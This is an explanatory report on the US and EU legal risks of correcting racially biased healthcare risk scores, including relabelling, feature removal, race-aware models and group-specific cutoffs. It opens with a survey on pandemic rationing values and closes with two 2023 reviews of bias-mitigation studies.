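Health professionals and laypeople gave similar answers in a 2020 survey about rationing life support during the pandemic. *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* (Buhr, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 1,067 laypeople and 478 health professionals. On a ten-point scale, laypeople gave saving the most lives an average of 9.0 and professionals gave it 8.8. Both groups strongly favoured having committees decide without knowing who the patients were. Laypeople were somewhat keener to involve patients in writing the policy (7.1 against 6.7). The sample was far from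 typical, since 86% had a university degree. Black and Hispanic respondents agreed less with the University of California policy that the survey tested.

Support for saving the most lives in a pandemic seems inconsistent with the court poll, where few people chose the option with the best total, although the two questions differ in stakes and wording. People's answers may not be stable even on a single question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites several studies of kidney allocation in which individuals' preferences were diverse and unstable. A hospital that consults its patients should therefore ask about its own programme, give real numbers for who would gain and lose a place, and ask more than once.

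## What the law allows

In the United States, corrections that ignore a patient's race carry much less legal risk than corrections that use it, and federal agencies widened that difference in 2025 and 2026.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. It requires intent but not ill will, so a hospital that lowers the cutoff for Black patients to correct an injustice may still commit it. *Disparate impact* means that a rule that doesn't mention race disadvantages one group without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, traces the Supreme Court's recognition of disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. In health care, plaintiffs have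 used the idea mainly in disability cases.

Two statutes matter most for risk models. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to health programmes and adds sex, age and disability. Nearly every American hospital takes Medicare payments and so has to comply with both.

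Unequal results alone never proved disparate impact under Title VI. According to EducationCounsel (2026), an education law and policy consultancy, a neutral rule had to have a significantly worse effect on one racial group. The test also required either that the rule served no legitimate purpose or that an alternative would have served its purpose at least as well with a smaller disparity.

The 2019 cost score automatically identified a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, so an investigator who compared only those shares would have seen no harm to Black patients. Comparing equally sick patients would have revealed the harm. The hospital could have argued that saving money was a legitimate purpose. But a model trained on avoidable cost found more of the avoidable spending and also raised the Black share of the top group. Such an alternative is relevant under the test, so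 a federal regulator would have had a credible case.

A claim of disparate treatment would have been much weaker, because the score did not use race. Showing that the hospital kept the score after learning about the gap would not have been enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of the harm it does to a group, not merely knowing it will cause that harm.

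### Federal agencies drop the effects test

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible, according to a later Justice Department rule in the Federal Register. The order also directed the Attorney General to start repealing the Title VI regulations that relied on disparate impact. The Justice Department changed its own regulations in December 2025.

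On 23 July 2026, the federal health department (HHS) announced a final rule, effective immediately, that ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. The department argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to balance their numbers by race. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination.

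The legal argument for the change has a solid basis. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court called it beyond dispute that Title VI "prohibits only intentional discrimination", and another agency's rule in the Federal Register (2026) relies on that passage. The effects test came from regulations, and *Sandoval* stopped private individuals from suing under them. After that, only federal agencies could enforce the test under Title VI, and HHS has now given it up.

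*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, lists the provisions that HHS removed. These were the ban on criteria that have a discriminatory effect, the duty to take affirmative action after past discrimination, and a provision that let providers give race special consideration when a programme was not adequately reaching a group. The last would have been the most natural regulatory support for a group-specific cutoff.

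HHS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, relying on an exception for matters such as grants and benefits. Opponents could challenge its use of that exception, and a later administration could try to restore the old regulations.

Federal courts disagree about whether Section 1557 has its own disparate-impact test for race. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece, argues that it does, and LeadingAge points out that the July rule changed only Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulations define many of their specific prohibitions by reference to HHS's Title VI regulations, which no longer contain a disparate-impact test. A patient who sued today over a biased cost label would first have to convince the court that Section 1557 has its own test.

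State law can still go further, because the Section 1557 regulations leave stronger state protections in place. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under a state law that covers hospitals. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from using software that discriminates "directly or indirectly" when they review whether care is necessary, although choosing patients for extra nursing is a different task. The executive order also told the Justice Department to look for legal problems with state disparate-impact laws, so these protections may be challenged too.

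### The rule on decision support tools

HHS wrote a rule specifically about tools like risk scores in 2024. It is section 92.210 of the regulations under Section 1557, and eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online copy, sets out three duties:

- Providers and insurers that receive federal health funding must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools".
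- They have "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using it leads to discrimination.

The ban took effect on 5 July 2024, and providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two duties. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions, including section 92.210, remained in force.

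The rule's definition of a tool covers anything a provider uses to support clinical decisions, automated or not, so a paper checklist counts. The law firm guide McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* lists tools that assess health or determine eligibility as covered. A score that helps a doctor decide who gets a care manager almost certainly qualifies. According to National Law Review, the rule excludes tools for activities such as billing, scheduling and fraud detection when these are unrelated to clinical decisions. An insurer's cost model would therefore probably fall outside the rule if it were used only for budgeting, but would be covered if it were also used to select patients.

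The 2019 commercial score did not use race, but it did use age and sex. On a literal reading of the rule, using those inputs is enough to trigger the third duty, which covers any discrimination that results from the tool's use, not just discrimination connected with the listed inputs. Diagnoses can also measure disability, so the duty would apply to all but a few healthcare risk models.

Even so, the rule focuses on a model's features, when the bias in a model like that one comes from the label. A hospital could list every feature without examining what the model predicts. The general ban still applies to a biased label, but its force depends on whether Section 1557 covers disparate impact by race, which is unsettled.

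#### What counts as a reasonable effort?

The regulation does not define the phrase. When HHS issued it, the department explained that it would consider:

- the provider's size and resources
- whether the provider used the tool as its developer intended or had customised it
- whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination
- whether the provider had a process for evaluating its tools

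A large hospital with its own data scientists should expect to do more than a rural clinic. Asking the vendor for a list of features, reading published studies of the tool and keeping track of complaints would all be evidence of effort.

None of this requires a hospital to stop using a tool or to remove race from it, and the rule does not prescribe a fairness measure. For a care management score, the most useful check would be to compare how sick patients in each group are at the same score, and to record what the hospital did about any gap. This would put a hospital in a better position than only deleting the race column.

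The agency that enforces the rule has also changed its priorities. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in Duke University's medical school admissions. A hospital that uses race to help Black patients may now be at greater risk from federal investigators than one whose race-blind score underestimates those patients' needs.

### Does the admissions ruling apply to patients?

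In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully used race in choosing students. The Court applied *strict scrutiny*, which lets an institution classify people by race only for a compelling reason and only by a method closely fitted to that reason. It objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the policies relied on stereotypes and had no end date.

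The Court applied the constitutional standard to Harvard, a private university, through Title VI. Private hospitals that take federal money must obey the same statute, so it is hard to argue that they can ignore the ruling, even though it did not concern health care and the Supreme Court has not decided how it applies to a clinical risk model.

People who think medicine is different can answer several of the Court's objections to the admissions policies. A doctor who uses race to estimate a patient's risk of diabetes takes nothing from anybody else. Correcting a risk model also has a measurable aim, since a hospital can count the chronic conditions of patients at its cutoff, and the correction can end once the gap between groups closes.

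These arguments are less convincing when places are limited. The Court reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. A care management programme with a fixed number of places is also zero-sum.

In late 2021, New York told doctors to count being non-White or Hispanic as a risk factor when deciding who should get scarce COVID-19 drugs. Federal courts dismissed challenges to the policy because the plaintiffs had not shown that it injured them, and did not decide whether it was lawful. When the Supreme Court declined to hear one of these cases in 2023, two justices wrote that any new attempt to ration treatment by race would deserve prompt review. Their statement has no legal force, but a hospital's lawyers would be unwise to ignore it.

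### A new label or fewer features

Changing the label is the legally safest correction because the new model does not use race and everyone faces the same cutoff. A White patient who loses a place loses it because other patients are predicted to be sicker. The Section 1557 regulations also let providers take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation, and using a better measure of illness clearly qualifies.

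The remaining risk comes from the developer's motive. A neutral rule can be unlawful if someone adopted it to harm a racial group, and federal officials now interpret this standard broadly. EducationCounsel describes a July 2026 Justice Department finding against the medical school at the University of California San Diego. After the 2023 ruling, the school stopped considering whether applicants belonged to an underrepresented minority and instead considered hardships such as low parental income. The department called this a "racial proxy" for achieving diversity.

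That finding is the department's opinion, not a court ruling. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which opponents argued the school board had adopted to change the school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so it has not settled when the law allows a race-neutral policy adopted in the hope of a particular racial result.

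A developer can reduce this risk by choosing the label for medical reasons and recording those reasons. Evidence that the new score predicts blood pressure, kidney function or hospital stays better than the old one would be a strong defence. An email explaining that the team chose the label with the highest Black share would greatly help the other side in a lawsuit. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the mixture of labels that selected the most Black patients, which was useful research but would be a risky way to choose a commercial product.

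Removing features to improve accuracy is nearly as safe legally. Past spending is not a protected characteristic, and a developer can test whether the model finds sick patients better without it. Deleting features only because they reveal race carries more legal risk, since race is then the reason for the change. It can also make the predictions worse, which would leave the developer without a medical justification.

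Timing matters for both corrections. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The Court distinguished this from designing a fairer exam before anyone takes it. *Ricci* was an employment case, but a cautious health system would use its new label for the next round of enrolment and let current patients keep their places.

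### Race in the model or in the cutoff

Using race as a feature is more open to legal challenge because a patient's recorded race directly changes the score. Better accuracy might not be a sufficient defence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court barred an employer from charging women more for pensions, even though women live longer on average. The Court reasoned that employment law protects individuals, who may not resemble the average member of their group. Nobody knows whether courts would apply that reasoning to medical predictions, since doctors routinely use averages.

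The model's purpose probably matters. A race term is easier to defend in a calculator that helps patients decide about a test than in one that changes their position in a queue. People on either side of a race adjustment can sue, as the lawsuits over kidney waiting time show. Sex is a somewhat safer feature than race because courts apply a less demanding constitutional standard to sex classifications and some biological differences are well documented. Both reasons apply to the extra points for women on the liver waiting list.

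Some legal scholars argue that using race to make a model more accurate is not discrimination. Deborah Hellman made a version of this argument in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), where she defended using race to determine which other information is relevant to a person. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argued that developers can take race into account in many ways and that only some of them disadvantage White people. On that view, courts should ask whether a method discriminates before they demand a special justification for it. Both articles appeared before the admissions ruling, and the Supreme Court has not adopted either position.

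Their argument is strongest for a developer who uses race to find and remove an error during training, then deploys a model that doesn't use race. It is weaker for a model that takes each patient's race as an input, and weakest for group-specific cutoffs.

Group-specific cutoffs are the correction most open to legal challenge, because two patients with the same score can get different decisions explicitly because of their race. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race. Congress has passed no equivalent for health care, but the employment ban covers both methods, which suggests that recalibrating each group's scores instead of changing the cutoffs would offer little legal protection. A court would probably recognize that both methods select the same patients.

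A hospital could argue that its cutoffs make up for a biased score. The Supreme Court accepts remedies for specific past discrimination that broke the law, but the hospital would have to show that such discrimination occurred. Adopting a cost label in good faith is a poor example of it, particularly now that HHS no longer treats a discriminatory effect as a violation of Title VI.

Group-specific cutoffs must also closely fit their purpose. Courts ask whether an institution could have achieved its aim without classifying people by race, and relabelling often makes that possible. Group-specific cutoffs therefore become harder to defend as the evidence for relabelling improves. They would be easiest to justify where missing diagnoses leave a gap that no race-neutral method can close, but the hospital would need good outside data to prove that such a gap exists. Adding places open to all patients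 or drawing lots near the cutoff avoids the issue, because neither depends on race.

### The European Union

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and still bans both direct discrimination and *indirect discrimination*, which closely resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive also lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. A biased cost label is therefore easier to challenge in the EU than under current federal practice in the United States, and a correction aimed at one group has a clearer legal basis there.

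The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers of high-risk systems. Such systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential healthcare services, and many AI medical devices. Article 10 requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to correct them.

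Ceccon and colleagues complain that developers must guess how much effort the Act requires. Representative data alone would not have corrected the 2019 score, because a model trained on Black patients' bills would still have understated their illness, however many of them the manufacturer added to its training data.

Detecting such a bias requires knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

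That exception suits an audit or a change of label, since the finished model doesn't need anyone's ethnicity. It is a poor fit for group-specific cutoffs, which require a patient's ethnicity every time that patient is considered. Another, practical obstacle is that many European health systems do not record ethnicity.

As adopted, the Act applied these data rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. It also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Developers should check the Act's current text before relying on either set of dates.

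### What two reviews offer hospitals

A hospital that has to show reasonable efforts would look for an accepted method, and researchers searched for one in two large reviews published in 2023.

Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, screened 11,500 citations for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and kept 58 studies. Seventeen measured how algorithms affect disparities, and 44 tested ways to reduce bias (three did both). Of the 17, eleven found that algorithms maintained or worsened disparities, five found that algorithms reduced them, and one found no disparity either way. Most of these 17 studies applied an algorithm to old records instead of following patients whose care it had guided. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in twelve and high in five.

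Leaving race out did not reliably prevent harm. Fourteen of the 18 algorithms in those studies did not use race, and most of the harmful ones were among those 14. But the gap between Black and White patients nearly closed after the United States introduced one race-neutral score, the Lung Allocation Score for transplants. Before the score, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for surgery within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the score was responsible, but the result is encouraging for hospitals that want to narrow a gap without the legal risk of using race.

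The 44 studies of corrections tested eight approaches, including removing race, adding it, changing the predicted outcome, adding other features and fitting separate models for Black and White patients. A hospital can therefore find published support for either using race or leaving it out.

Cary, Zink and colleagues wrote *Mitigating Racial and Ethnic Bias and Advancing Health Equity in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) in response to the proposed version of section 92.210. They reviewed 109 articles (45 applications, 16 frameworks and 48 reviews or opinion pieces) and found no consensus on a single best practice for complying with the rule. Almost every article that tested a technical correction reported some success, but this may be because researchers seldom publish failures.

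Only seven of the articles compared different corrections, and only one described a correction in use in clinical practice. Cary and colleagues found no prospective studies, which would have followed patients from when a correction was introduced. Fewer than half of the 45 applications provided reusable computer code. The review's search ended in August 2022, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps. But a hospital that relied on this literature would mostly be citing tests on past records, and would need to check any correction on its own patients.
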